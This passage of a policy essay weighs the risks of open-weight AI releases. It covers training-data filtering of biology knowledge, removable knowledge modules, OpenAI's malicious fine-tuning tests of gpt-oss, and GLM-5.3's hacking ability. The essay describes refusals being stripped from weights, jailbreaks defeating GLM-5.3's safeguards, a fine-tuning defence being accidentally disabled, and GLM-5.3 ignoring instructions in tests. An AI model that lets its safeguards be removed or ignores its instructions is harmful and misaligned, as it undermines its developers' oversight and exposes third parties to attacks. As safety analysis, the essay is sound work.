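When the models could see all the answer options together, filtering removed between 40% and 50% of their advantage over guessing. When they judged each answer separately, filtering removed nearly all of that advantage. Some of what remained in the first format may come from skill at multiple-choice tests rather than knowledge of biology. Filtering barely reduced the models' general knowledge, especially with the weak filter. But even the unfiltered model lacked expert knowledge, so the experiment shows that filtering can prevent a model from acquiring a modest amount of knowledge, but not how it would affect a model that rivals a virologist.

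The team next tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge by fine-tuning them for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of scientific text about the filtered subject. The models still resisted, and withstood over ten times as much fine-tuning as models with the best defences added after training. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles didn't restore the missing knowledge either. But it quickly disabled a rival defence called circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's processing of harmful subjects, so a user could remove that safeguard accidentally.

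Filtering failed when the facts were in the prompt. The team wrote 1,000 questions, each based on the summary of a biology paper, and included the summary in the prompt. The filtered models did well, as did the unfiltered one. Filtering had removed the models' own knowledge of the subject but not their ability to read and reason about it. Adding circuit breaking helped, but no combination of defences worked when the testers both fine-tuned a model and supplied the text.

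This failure matters because many people now use models that search the web. O'Brien and colleagues reply that someone with a search tool could find the same page without the model's help. That is a fair answer where the page is easy to understand, but a novice may not know which paper to look for or how to apply it, and a capable model could help with both. Filtering gives more protection where the information is hard to find.

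The team also tried teaching a model false biology to make it harder to correct. This did not work and often raised the filtered models' scores on the dangerous questions. The team suspects that the false texts still familiarised the model with the subject.

### Is that enough resistance?

The attack on the filtered models took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, which a small company could easily afford. O'Brien and colleagues admit that 10,000 steps isn't many, because anyone able to run a hundred could probably run thousands more at little extra cost.

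They think a shortage of good training text might be a bigger obstacle. The dataset they used, together with its companion datasets and tests, cost more than $200,000 to make and covers only fairly harmless biology. A collection of dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble, and the person assembling it would need to know what to include. But nobody has established how large or how good the collection would have to be.

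Filtering therefore protects best against amateurs who download a model for expertise they lack. It protects much less against a well-funded laboratory with its own biologists, though such a laboratory also gains less from the model. One skilled group could also retrain a filtered model and republish it for everyone else, just as people already republish models after removing their refusals.

### Larger models

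Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many parameters as the models in *Deep Ignorance*. The main follow-ups in 2026 used even smaller models, but trained them at several sizes to see how the results changed with size.

Rathi and Radford filtered words and phrases about medicine out of the training data for models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. This kept more of the useful surrounding text than removing whole documents, and the filtering became more effective as the models grew. Their largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. When they removed whole documents instead, the fraction was about 1/30. The model trained without the medical words and phrases scored close to chance on two medical exams and, in one answer, said that bone cysts are "a type of bacteria". It did not perform noticeably worse in subjects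 outside biology and medicine.

Their word-filtered model also learned to refuse medical questions more readily than the unfiltered one did, which answers a common worry that a model can't learn to refuse questions about a subject if it lacks knowledge of it.

Those results are encouraging, but a filter always misses something, and a model may learn from what it misses. Radford saw this with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model trained on English web pages, which picked up some basic French from the few French sentences scattered through them. Casper and colleagues consider it unclear whether larger models, which learn more from each example, will need ever more thorough filters. They add that filtering seems to work for whole fields of science but has failed for some narrower topics.

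In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tried to strengthen filtering by also training models against the removed material. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting the filtered-out medical texts. They then measured how much medical text each model needed to match an unfiltered one. At about a billion parameters, a model trained with filtering alone needed 0.10 million tokens, while one also trained against the removed texts needed 2.09 million, about 20 times as many. In their smallest models the difference was only threefold, so this method also worked better as models got larger.

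Even 2.09 million tokens is only 0.01% of the model's pretraining data. This result does not necessarily contradict *Deep Ignorance*, whose models resisted 305 million tokens, because the teams measured different things. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicted the wording of medical papers, which it can improve by picking up their vocabulary and style. O'Brien and colleagues asked their models factual questions. The models also differed in size and subject, so these experiments don't show how long the newer method would protect a model against relearning dangerous facts.

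### Removable modules

Filtering training data makes a model less useful to legitimate users, because a model trained without information about dangerous viruses can't help anyone develop a vaccine against them. A developer could train one model on filtered data for the public and another on the full data for approved laboratories, but training a leading model twice would be extremely expensive.

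*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to produce versions of a model with and without sensitive knowledge from one training run. This is the work by Anthropic and the research company AE Studio that Amodei called promising in July 2026. For each sensitive subject, the developer adds a small module to every layer of the model. When the model trains on a virology paper, the virology modules always learn from it, while the rest of the model learns from it only some of the time. Most of the specialised knowledge therefore collects in those modules, which the developer can later delete while leaving the rest of the model intact.

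They first tried this on children's stories, with separate modules for themes such as alien encounters and deadlines. With the alien module in place and the deadline module removed, the model predicted alien stories almost as well as a normal model. On deadline stories, it did only as well as a normal model that had completed 61% of its training. It could still partly predict deadline stories because predicting any story mostly requires ordinary English.

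They then built models with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. Removing a module worked about as well as filtering its subject out of the training data, at model sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Removing a module also resisted fine-tuning much better than unlearning did.

Modules were clearly better than filtering when half the training data had no subject labels. On the subjects targeted for removal, the filtered models performed as well as a normal model that had completed 85% of its training, while the modular models performed as well as one that had completed 60%. A filter lets unlabelled virology papers through, and the whole model learns from them. With modules, the virology module seems to absorb much of that material because it already specialises in the subject. Labels on real training data will always contain errors,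 so this tolerance of poor labelling may be the method's most useful property.

A developer could delete the dangerous modules before publishing the weights and keep the complete model on its own servers for approved users. Gladstein's dissident could run the published version privately, but a vaccine laboratory would still need the developer's permission to use the virology module.

The method is far from ready for that. Roland and colleagues tested it against only about 0.5 million tokens of fine-tuning, roughly a 600th of the amount used in *Deep Ignorance*, and they expect a more determined attacker to recover some of the ability. They haven't tested it at the scale of the leading models, and they don't know whether the separation survives post-training, when developers turn a raw model into a useful assistant.

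### Facts and skills

Dangerous capabilities in biology depend heavily on particular facts. Researchers learned these facts, such as how a certain virus behaves, through experiments, and a model that wasn't trained on the results can't easily work them out. The facts appear in a small share of documents, so a developer can remove many of them from the training data without much damage to the model's other capabilities.

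Breaking into a computer system depends more on general skill. An attacker reads code closely, notices where it does something its author didn't intend, and works out how to exploit that. A developer could filter hacking manuals out of the training data, but a model that has learned to write and repair complicated software has already learned most of what it needs to find such flaws. Removing that ability might mean removing the programming skill that most customers pay for.

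A model can also practise hacking by attacking a test machine, getting the result immediately, and trying again. Practising virology requires a laboratory, living samples and weeks of waiting.

Z.AI's experience fits this account. The company writes in the model card *GLM-5.3* that the model has the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that "every gain comes from post-training". Cyber ability "developed faster than we expected" as Z.AI increased post-training, and GLM-5.3 more than doubled GLM-5.2's scores on tests of exploiting software flaws. Z.AI therefore made its model much better at hacking without repeating pretraining, the stage where filtering happens.

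Filtering may still help against cyberattacks. The shared base model may have been trained on a lot of text about computer security, and the post-training tasks, which Z.AI doesn't describe in the model card, may have included security exercises. A model never trained on text about security might have improved more slowly. But a developer that filters its pretraining data can't assume that the model will still be bad at hacking after months of training on programming.

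The cybersecurity module that Roland and colleagues removed doesn't settle the matter either. The module learned from security research papers, while the main part of the model learned from a large collection of ordinary code. Deleting the module made the model worse at predicting security papers. Roland and colleagues did not test whether it also made the model worse at finding flaws in software, the ability that matters to someone defending a hospital network.

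Biology requires reasoning as well as facts, both to design an experiment and to work out why it failed. A strong model can apply its reasoning to papers that a user supplies, so removing facts may offer less protection as models improve. For now, the two fields differ enough to justify treating them separately.

Filtering also works poorly against harmful tendencies. Models trained without toxic text have sometimes been easier to provoke into harmful behaviour than models that had seen it. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because being abusive or agreeing to a harmful request requires no precise knowledge. If they are right, filtering offers little help against loss of control, since a tendency to deceive or resist shutdown doesn't depend on particular facts that a developer could remove from the training data.

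### Where "cannot be made safe" is true now

If a finished model already has a dangerous ability in biology or cyberattack, that ability cannot be made safe, because no published method removes it in a way that survives determined fine-tuning. A developer deciding whether to release the model should therefore judge it by what it can do after someone has removed its refusals, as Thinking Machines did with Inkling.

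Developers still cannot make cyberattack capabilities safe, even in models they have yet to train. No one has shown how to build a model that is excellent at programming but poor at hacking, and post-training can improve both together. Developers must choose between publishing a model that programs well but can also attack systems, publishing a weaker model, and publishing nothing.

The claim that dangerous capabilities cannot be removed before release is too strong for biology. Filtering dangerous biology out of the training data can greatly reduce a model's capabilities in that area with little loss of general ability, and the reduction can be harder to reverse than any refusal. However, the evidence comes from small models and harmless substitutes for the real danger, and an earlier attempt at filtering on OpenAI's gpt-oss did not work. A filter alone is therefore not enough to justify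 publishing a powerful model, but a developer that intends to publish and never tries filtering can't fairly claim that the biological danger was impossible to remove.

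## How much danger one release adds

Even if nobody can remove a model's dangerous abilities, publishing it may add little risk. OpenAI and Thinking Machines have defended releases on that ground. That argument is much harder to make for Z.AI's GLM-5.3, published in August 2026.

### The marginal-risk test

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) argues that critics of open models should show how much harm the models add. Critics had mostly listed harmful things someone could do with an open model. The paper says these lists prove little, because a criminal could do many of the same things with a search engine or a closed model. A critic should instead describe the attack, estimate how much of that harm already happens without open models, and examine existing defences. Only then can the critic show what open models add. The critic should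 also consider how easily people could defend against the added harm, and state any assumptions.

They applied this standard to existing studies of seven kinds of misuse, including phishing, disinformation and biological weapons, and found that most fell short. A study might show that a chatbot could explain something dangerous but not check whether a person could find the same information just as easily online. The evidence was better for fake sexual images of real people, which open image generators had clearly made easier to produce.

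The language models of early 2024 were poor hackers, so these findings are now mostly history, but developers still use the method.

### gpt-oss

OpenAI applied the test to its own model, gpt-oss, before publishing the weights in August 2025. Its researchers trained the model for harmful uses, as an attacker might, and called this malicious fine-tuning. Testing the model only as shipped would have been of little use, because users could remove its refusals.

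OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes two tests, one for biology and one for hacking. For biology, the researchers collected tasks related to creating biological threats and trained a model on them with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks repeatedly and training strengthens whatever worked. The model could browse the web during training, which made the test more realistic because a model that lacks a fact can often look it up. For hacking, they had the model write and run code to solve capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text.

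The retrained models did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had already judged to be below "High" in both biology and hacking. "High" is the level at which OpenAI's policy calls for stronger safeguards. Compared with other open-weight models, gpt-oss might "marginally increase biological capabilities" but did not substantially advance what open models could do. The researchers say these results contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

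Comparing gpt-oss with o3 sets an upper limit on the danger. If o3 wasn't good enough to help much with a weapon, a weaker model wasn't either. But the comparison doesn't measure the risk added by releasing gpt-oss, because o3 ran on OpenAI's servers, where the company could monitor its use and close accounts. An attacker choosing a model to retrain in 2025 would have compared gpt-oss with other open-weight models, and in biology gpt-oss may have been slightly better than those.

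Malicious fine-tuning is a far more demanding test than counting how often a model refuses harmful questions. But it measures only what one team achieved with 2025 methods, and people can keep applying newer methods to the copies they downloaded. The results are therefore a minimum estimate of what gpt-oss can do. A year later, Greg Brockman admitted that OpenAI had underestimated the hacking abilities of its closed models, which it knew at least as well as gpt-oss.

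A small increase in ability can also produce a larger increase in danger. Suppose an attack has ten steps and a model succeeds at each one 80% of the time, so it completes the whole attack 10.7% of the time. A model that is 5% better at every step, succeeding 84% of the time, completes the attack 17.5% of the time, which is over 60% more often. Real attacks don't fit this calculation exactly, because a person can retry a failed step or do it by hand. But a tester who scores each skill separately could report a small improvement and miss the larger increase in completed attacks.

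### When every release raises the baseline

Once gpt-oss was public, the next developer could include it among the models used as a baseline for its own. If the next model is 5% more dangerous than anything available, its developer can call the added risk small and release it, and the developer after that starts from the higher level. When each of *n* releases adds a fraction *r*, the danger grows to (1 + *r*)^*n* times its original level. Twenty releases that each add 5% would multiply the danger by about 2.65, even though each developer truthfully reported a small increase.

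The same objection applies to Thinking Machines' assessment of Inkling, which compared it with existing open-weight models. Each assessment in a long series of this kind could be correct, and the danger could still rise by a large amount that nobody would have approved in one step.

One fix is to compare every model with those available on a fixed date. If the limit were 10% above that level, a second release that adds 5% would exceed it, since 1.05 squared is 1.1025. But a fixed baseline makes less sense as time passes. Suppose public models have reached 2.65 times the original danger, and a new company wants to publish one at twice the original. The rule would forbid the release, but withholding the model would protect nobody because attackers could already download stronger ones.

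The figure of 2.65 is also correct only if the releases build on each other. If two companies publish equally capable models in the same week, each can report an increase of 5%, but the total increase is still about 5%. Many releases only match the leading open model, and counting them exaggerates the problem.

Releasing a model makes later releases easier to justify, because the next, slightly stronger model looks harmless by comparison. Developers can foresee this effect, but comparing a new model only with those already released leaves it out.

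### GLM-5.3

Z.AI announced on 14 August 2026 that it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. During that time it tested the model, strengthened its controls, and gave access only to selected security partners. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.AI also acknowledged it could not control how people changed or used the model after publication. Z.AI published the weights at the end of the month.

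Axios reported that Z.AI had specifically trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments, although the company had presented the model's hacking ability, or at least how quickly it developed, as a surprise. The ability was therefore not simply a by-product of the model getting better at programming, but nobody outside Z.AI knows how much of the gain came from this training.

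Z.AI argued that the release would help defenders. "An open world cannot have only open attack surfaces," it wrote on X. "It must also have an open shield." It said its GLM models had already found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high in severity, including some in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most servers. It also offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers. These are real benefits, but Z.AI could have provided them from its own servers without releasing the weights.

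How much danger the release added depends on which models it is compared with. The scores below come from Z.AI's model card, *GLM-5.3*. CyberGym tests how well a model finds known flaws, while ExploitBench and ExploitGym test whether it can turn flaws into working attacks. ExploitGym scores are problems solved out of 869.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Best other open-weight model | GLM-5.3 | Best closed model |
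|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 77.2% | 83.3% | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench | 24.4% | 32.2% | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| ExploitGym, two hours | 29 | 36 | 105 | 216 |
| ExploitGym, six hours | 39 | 70 | 130 | 293 |

GLM-5.3 was barely better at finding software flaws than the open-weight models people could already download, but it was far better than any of them at exploiting flaws. It was still well behind the best closed models at exploitation. A developer could therefore report almost no marginal risk by choosing CyberGym, which tests finding flaws, or by including closed models in the baseline.

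GLM-5.3's threefold lead in the two-hour test comes partly from speed. Z.AI assumed that GLM-5.3 produces 115 tokens a second and that Kimi K3, its closest open rival on ExploitGym, produces only 40. At those speeds, Kimi K3 takes six hours to write about as much as GLM-5.3 writes in two. Given roughly the same amount of text, GLM-5.3 solved 105 problems and Kimi K3 solved 70, so GLM-5.3 solved 50% more. The threefold figure is still valid because attackers also value speed, but it overstates the difference in skill.

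The closed models belong in the baseline only to the extent that attackers can use them. Some attackers can, through jailbreaks or stolen accounts, but they could lose access at any moment. For an attacker who can't get reliable help from a closed model, GLM-5.3 was a large improvement on what was available in July.

GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters, far too many for a home computer, so most people would have to rent a server to run it. Hugging Face still counted about 410,000 downloads in a month. The number of users is probably much smaller, because automated systems often download the same files repeatedly.

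### What outside testers found

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published an assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September. The center called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model to date and put it about four months behind the leading American models, according to Ariel Blanco's *GLM-5.3* (2026), an article on the blog of the web host Donweb.

Anthropic published its own report on 29 September. Its researchers tested whether GLM-5.3 and Claude Mythos Preview, the model Anthropic had restricted in April, could exploit known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. GLM-5.3 built complete working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference too small to show that either was better. Z.AI's score of 54.4% on the same benchmark is much higher because it includes credit for partial progress.

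In another Anthropic test, with 100 tasks drawn from a different set of software flaws, GLM-5.3 took full control of the program in 4% of attempts and Mythos Preview in 6%. GLM-5.2 never did. Anthropic also gave GLM-5.3 to an expert for a day. With less than an hour of the expert's attention, the model found several unknown flaws in a popular browser and turned them into a working attack. Anthropic says it reported the flaws to the browser's maker.

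Anthropic's testers got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, depending on the method. Fasano and colleagues report that the same methods failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Removing the refusals from GLM-5.3's weights cost about $4,400 in computing on the first attempt, with almost no loss of ability. Other people had posted versions without the refusals within days of the release, so an attacker doesn't have to pay even that. Blanco points out that the testers didn't run the resulting code, so the tests measured the model's willingness to help rather than whether the help would have worked.

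Fasano and colleagues call the safeguards lax. Z.AI could probably have lowered the 64% figure with more careful training, but not the 100% figure, since researchers have broken the refusals of every open-weight model they have seriously attacked. The comparison with Claude therefore reflects the difference between open and closed models more than how careful Z.AI was.

Anthropic sells access to closed models and competes with Z.AI, so it benefits commercially from a report that a free rival is dangerous. Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026) describes large commercial interests in the dispute between Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. Z.AI also has investors to please. CAISI reported in July that the company had listed its shares in Hong Kong in January, at a value of $7 billion, and planned a second listing in Shanghai. The American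 government is not a neutral judge of a Chinese model either.

Their findings about the model's ability nonetheless agree, and other testers' results support them. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). The security research firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks, and it completed three at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reported that this was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model. In separate tests, the model repeatedly ignored instructions, which would make it less dependable for both attackers and defenders.

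All these assessments came too late to affect the release. CAISI published its findings almost three weeks after the weights came out, and the Japanese institute published on 30 October. CAISI's assessment of the previous model was also late, finishing on 8 July after Z.AI released the model on 16 June. The developer of a closed model can still tighten its filters after a late assessment, but here the findings could only help defenders know what to expect.

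### Has it done serious harm?

Lambert accepts that GLM-5.3 crosses the level of ability people associated with Mythos, but he played down the danger on 6 October. By then, more than a month after the release, nobody had publicly traced a serious attack to the model. He added that, according to the public record, most known attacks that used AI involved closed models, not open ones. He also admitted that he had a lot to learn about how the security world works and that the real answer would take years, according to Blanco.

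Public reports of misuse are weak evidence of whether open or closed models do more harm. Anthropic and OpenAI can report misuse that they find in their logs, but Z.AI has no logs of what people do with downloaded copies of GLM-5.3. Closed models would therefore appear in more reports even if open models caused as many attacks. Victims usually can't tell whose model was used. Hugging Face had a detailed log of the July break-in and still didn't know whose models had done it until OpenAI came forward.

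The lack of traced attacks that Lambert cites is weak evidence that none happened, because tracing is poor for open-weight models. As an invented example, suppose there was a 50% chance that criminals used GLM-5.3 in a serious attack during its first month, and a 20% chance that investigators would publicly trace such an attack to the model. After a month with no traced attack, the chance that one happened would fall only to about 44%. If investigators could trace 80% of such attacks, it would fall to about 17%.

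His argument works better against the most extreme predictions. If attackers shut down hospitals across a country, people would notice even if no one identified the model used, and nothing like that happened in September. But criminals need time to build tools around a new model, and spies try to keep successful break-ins hidden, so a month is a short test of less extreme predictions.

The "Black October" disclosures are also hard to interpret, because a flood of disclosures can come from defenders who search for flaws with AI or from attackers whose break-ins reveal the flaws they used. When Lambert returned to the subject at the end of that month, the number of known vulnerabilities was rising exponentially, and the *Wall Street Journal* had reported that the people who respond to attacks were under strain. He thought this looked like "the system working", since it meant that more people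 were trying to repair the internet. The cryptocurrency exchange Binance also paused withdrawals that week after hackers were suspected of stealing billions. Lambert gave this little weight because cryptocurrency companies had suffered large thefts long before AI could help.

### The autumn attacks

Official figures for the autumn show a clear increase in attacks that use AI, but say much less about open-weight models.

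The UK's National Cyber Security Centre comes closest to blaming open models for the rise in AI-assisted hacking. On 24 November it reported "a marked rise" since September, as attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to other models, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). This is good evidence that attackers use open models, and the rise began soon after GLM-5.3 came out. But it doesn't show whether attackers used GLM-5.3, or how many attacks relied on open models rather than resold access. If either became unavailable, attackers who relied on it might switch to the other.

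Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). That is more than seven times the earlier daily rate. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, but the count doesn't show which AI models were used. It may also overstate the number of separate attacks, because one flaw in a popular product can lead hundreds of companies to report a breach in the same week.

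On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October (Newsweek, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks*, 2026). "AI-enabled" covers both a hacker using a stolen Claude account and one running GLM-5.3 on a rented server.

The term "open-source AI" causes further confusion because it can refer to agents, which are programs that give a model tools and a series of tasks. In August researchers at the security company Dream found that attackers had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, according to Axios. An open-source agent can run on a closed model, so this case doesn't establish that the attackers used open weights. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that hackers were talking about GLM-5.2 on Russian-language forums in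 June. Those discussions are weak evidence too, because they show interest in the model but not what anyone did with it.

The British agency also said that the attacks were existing types made faster, cheaper and more persistent, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen. This fits Lambert's view that open models speed up an existing trend. But it doesn't mean the marginal risk is small, because criminals can try a cheaper attack on many more victims.

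An open-weight model can be much cheaper to use than a closed model that does the same task equally well. The UK's AISI compared Claude Opus 4.5 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model, on hacking tasks that both could solve every time. A task cost $12.50 with Opus 4.5 and $0.28 with V4-Pro, so an attacker with $1,000 could attempt 80 tasks with the first or about 3,500 with the second. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, and running a model on one's own machines may cost more or less. A marginal-risk test that compares only what models can do would show no difference between the two on these tasks, despite the gap in price.

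### The lag in cyberattack

The open–closed lag is the time that open-weight models take to match what the best closed models could do. It matters for marginal risk because it is the time defenders have before an ability that only closed models offer becomes available to everyone without safeguards.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag at four to seven months. The institute had measured six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

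The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, ranging from work a data analyst could do to work that needs an expert with ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a model that was five months older.

The higher figure comes from longer attacks on simulated networks. One attack has 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months earlier. AISI considers this weaker evidence because it has few such networks and can't always tell whether a model got stuck because it lacked hacking skill or lost track of a long plan. The networks also had no defenders.

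AISI warned that its results did not predict whether open models would match Mythos Preview's big jump in ability in April. GLM-5.3 matched it less than five months later, at least in building exploits. CAISI's estimate of the lag is similar, at four months. So the lag did not grow when the closed models leapt ahead, which weakens the hope that the most dangerous abilities would stay out of reach for longer.

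Measuring the lag behind closed models in months also understates how much an attacker gains on the day of an open-weight release. The new model may be no more capable than a closed one from five months earlier, but it can do the attacker's work without refusing.

### Why the figure doesn't apply to biology

AISI tested only hacking and warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from the results. There are good reasons to expect biology to be different.

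Biology skills depend more than hacking skills on facts in the training data, so how far an open model lags behind the best closed models in biology depends more on what its developer includes. A model might stay years behind if its developer filters out dangerous papers, but many of those papers are public, so a model trained on everything might hardly lag at all. An average lag across developers would be of little use, because an attacker can choose the model from the least careful one.

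The danger a model adds is much harder to measure in biology than in cybersecurity. Testers can run a piece of attack code to see whether it works, but they can't have a novice try to grow a dangerous virus, so they have to use written questions and harmless laboratory tasks. Two models with the same score on written questions might differ greatly in how well they help someone whose experiment has failed.

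The same number of months would also be worth less in biology, where defences take much longer to prepare than software repairs.

Lambert's way of checking for harm transfers no better to biological attacks. Cyberattacks happen every day, so a large increase shows up in the figures within weeks, even if nobody can say which model was responsible. Biological attacks are so rare that the harm from a dangerous release might not show up for years. Suppose a model raised the yearly chance of a man-made pandemic from 0.1% to 0.4%. The chance of a year without one would fall only from 99.9% to 99.6%, so a first year without one would be almost no evidence about whether releasing the model had been a mistake.

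## Whether the liberty argument still holds for more capable systems

If a single release can add real danger, as GLM-5.3 probably did for hacking, anyone who defends publication on grounds of liberty has to show either that the freedom is worth the danger or that someone else is responsible for the danger. The arguments from free will, ownership, privacy and power were easier to make when language models could do nothing worse than produce unpleasant text.

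### Harm to others

The English philosopher John Stuart Mill wrote in *On Liberty* (1859) that his subject was civil liberty, meaning the limits of society's power over the individual, and not "the so-called Liberty of the Will." People easily confuse civil liberty with free will when they talk about open weights. A person can have free will in a country that bans poison, because the ban removes one option and leaves the ability to choose intact. A developer that withholds a model also removes an option. People who defend release by appealing to free will therefore have to explain why others should have this particular option, and the value of free will isn't enough to justify it.

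Mill held that society may punish conduct that harms others when this is needed to protect itself, but may only advise or avoid people whose conduct affects no one else. Philosophers call this the harm principle. Harm to others is necessary to justify interference, but not always sufficient. For example, anyone who succeeds in a crowded profession harms the people who wanted the same place, but Mill did not think society should interfere.

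Much of what people do with uncensored models harms nobody else. Hartford's novelist can write about murder, and an adult can ask blunt questions about drugs, without giving society a reason to step in. That part of the ownership argument holds equally well for strong and weak models. But the same download may also give the user the ability to attack a hospital's network, which Mill's principle doesn't protect.

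Mill's own example of a dangerous product with honest uses was poison. He thought a government would be right to ban it if people bought it only to commit murder. But people also need poison for useful purposes, and restrictions aimed at murderers affect them too. Mill thought such restrictions wrong the buyer, who loses some liberty, more than the seller, because selling is a social act that governments may regulate. Applied to AI, this means that the needs of the people who would download a model matter much more than the developer's wish to publish it. A developer who regards weights as speech would reject the comparison with selling, but the danger comes from running the file, not from anything a person could learn by reading it.

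Mill then compared ways of controlling the sale of poisons. He accepted warning labels, because no buyer could want to be unaware that the product was poisonous. Requiring a doctor's certificate for every sale would make honest purchases expensive and sometimes impossible. He preferred a register in which the seller would record the time, the buyer's name and address, the type and amount of poison, and the buyer's answer when asked what it was for. A buyer without a prescription might have to bring a witness. This would barely hinder honest buyers but would make it much harder for a poisoner to escape detection.

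A closed model that logs requests and serves any adult who gives a name comes close to this arrangement. Companies are now stricter. Anthropic's vetting of security researchers resembles the doctor's certificate, and a model's refusal resembles a chemist's refusal to sell at all, so Mill's reasoning supports the logs much better than the refusals. Even the logs go further than he proposed, because they can show what a dissident believes, whom she trusts and what she plans to do, while a chemist's register shows only that someone bought arsenic.

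Nobody can keep such a register for published weights, which, as Casper and colleagues note, people can use without oversight. Hugging Face could record the name of everyone who downloads a file, but each of those people can pass the file on. Poison also runs out, so a poisoner who wants more has to buy it again, whereas any number of people can use one copy of a model to commit any number of crimes.

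Part of Mill's compromise still works if the register covers the other things an attacker needs. Most people have to rent a server to run a model the size of GLM-5.3, and the server's owner can record who rented it. Someone who wants to build a virus will probably order synthetic DNA, and the manufacturer can check the buyer. Greenblatt, in *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, thinks strict checks on DNA orders could remove most of the biological risk from models that only help amateurs, but he doesn't think they would be enough once models can contribute to advanced research on new weapons. Hacking has no equivalent of the DNA order, because the attacker needs only a computer and a target that is online.

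Mill also has a good reply to people who want restrictions. He warned that governments can abuse their power to prevent crime more easily than their power to punish it, because almost any freedom makes some crime easier. Cash and encryption both do, for example. Mill objected to limiting the number of pubs, which would inconvenience everyone because a few people drank too much. He preferred to restrict individuals who had already done harm, for example by penalising a man convicted of drunken violence if he got drunk again. A developer that keeps its weights private can do something similar by closing an abuser's account. Once the weights are public, nobody can single out the abuser in this way, so the only restrictions left are those that affect everyone.

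### The supplier's share of the blame

The free-will argument works only if the wrongdoer's guilt clears the supplier of blame. The best-known version of this idea is in *Causation in the Law*, by the legal scholars H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. Roughly, when someone does harm freely, deliberately and knowingly, people treat that act as the cause and don't trace the harm further back to whoever made it possible.

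This is a sensible rule about causes, but a person can be at fault without being the cause in this sense. Suppose a house-sitter goes out and leaves the front door open. A burglar freely decides to walk in and steal the television. The owner will blame the house-sitter as well as the burglar, because keeping burglars out was part of the house-sitter's job.

A shopkeeper who sells a thousand kitchen knives can foresee that someone may use one in a stabbing, but few people would blame him, because the knives are very useful and the attacker could easily have found another one. This excuse does not depend on the attacker's free will. Whether releasing a model does more good than harm likewise depends on how useful it is and how much danger it adds. If a developer's tests show that its model can help a novice grow a dangerous virus, and is much better at this than any available model, the developer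 cannot use the shopkeeper's excuse.

A developer can still be blamed for harm it didn't test for. People would not forgive a drug company that skipped its trials and then said it had no idea the pills were harmful. As models become more capable in general, it gets harder for a developer to claim that it had no reason to test.

The best parallel defence of supplying dangerous things to the public comes from the gun debate. In *Is There a Right to Own a Gun?*, the philosopher Michael Huemer (2003) points out that a gun makes it easier to do wrong, but that the wrong still requires a separate decision. We don't normally prohibit things just because they make wrongdoing easier. Huemer accepts that the total harm from guns could justify overriding the right to own one, but says this would not show that the right never existed.

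Most of Huemer's case rests on self-defence. He imagines a killer who breaks into a house where the victim keeps a gun by the bed. As the victim reaches for it, a third person grabs the gun and runs away, and the killer stabs the victim to death. Huemer thinks the third person has done something close to murder. He argues that a government that bans guns does much the same to everyone who would have defended themselves with one. Since it is wrong to murder one person even to prevent several killings, he concludes that a gun ban would be justified only if it saved many times more lives than were lost because of it.

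The parallel works fairly well for hacking. If a government had banned GLM-5.2 a week before the break-in at Hugging Face, it would have taken away a defensive tool. But Huemer's argument is stronger against a ban on owning weights than against a company's decision not to release its own, because his thief takes something from the victim, while a company that never publishes a model takes nothing away.

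Huemer also allows for a ban if the harm is great enough. If "many times" means ten, and Greenblatt's estimate of 100,000 deaths a year from AI-aided biological weapons is right, Huemer's test would permit a ban that caused fewer than 10,000 deaths a year by depriving people of a defence. Nobody has counted the lives that open-weight models save, but it would be surprising if they saved that many people from biological attack, since having a model doesn't protect its owner from a virus.

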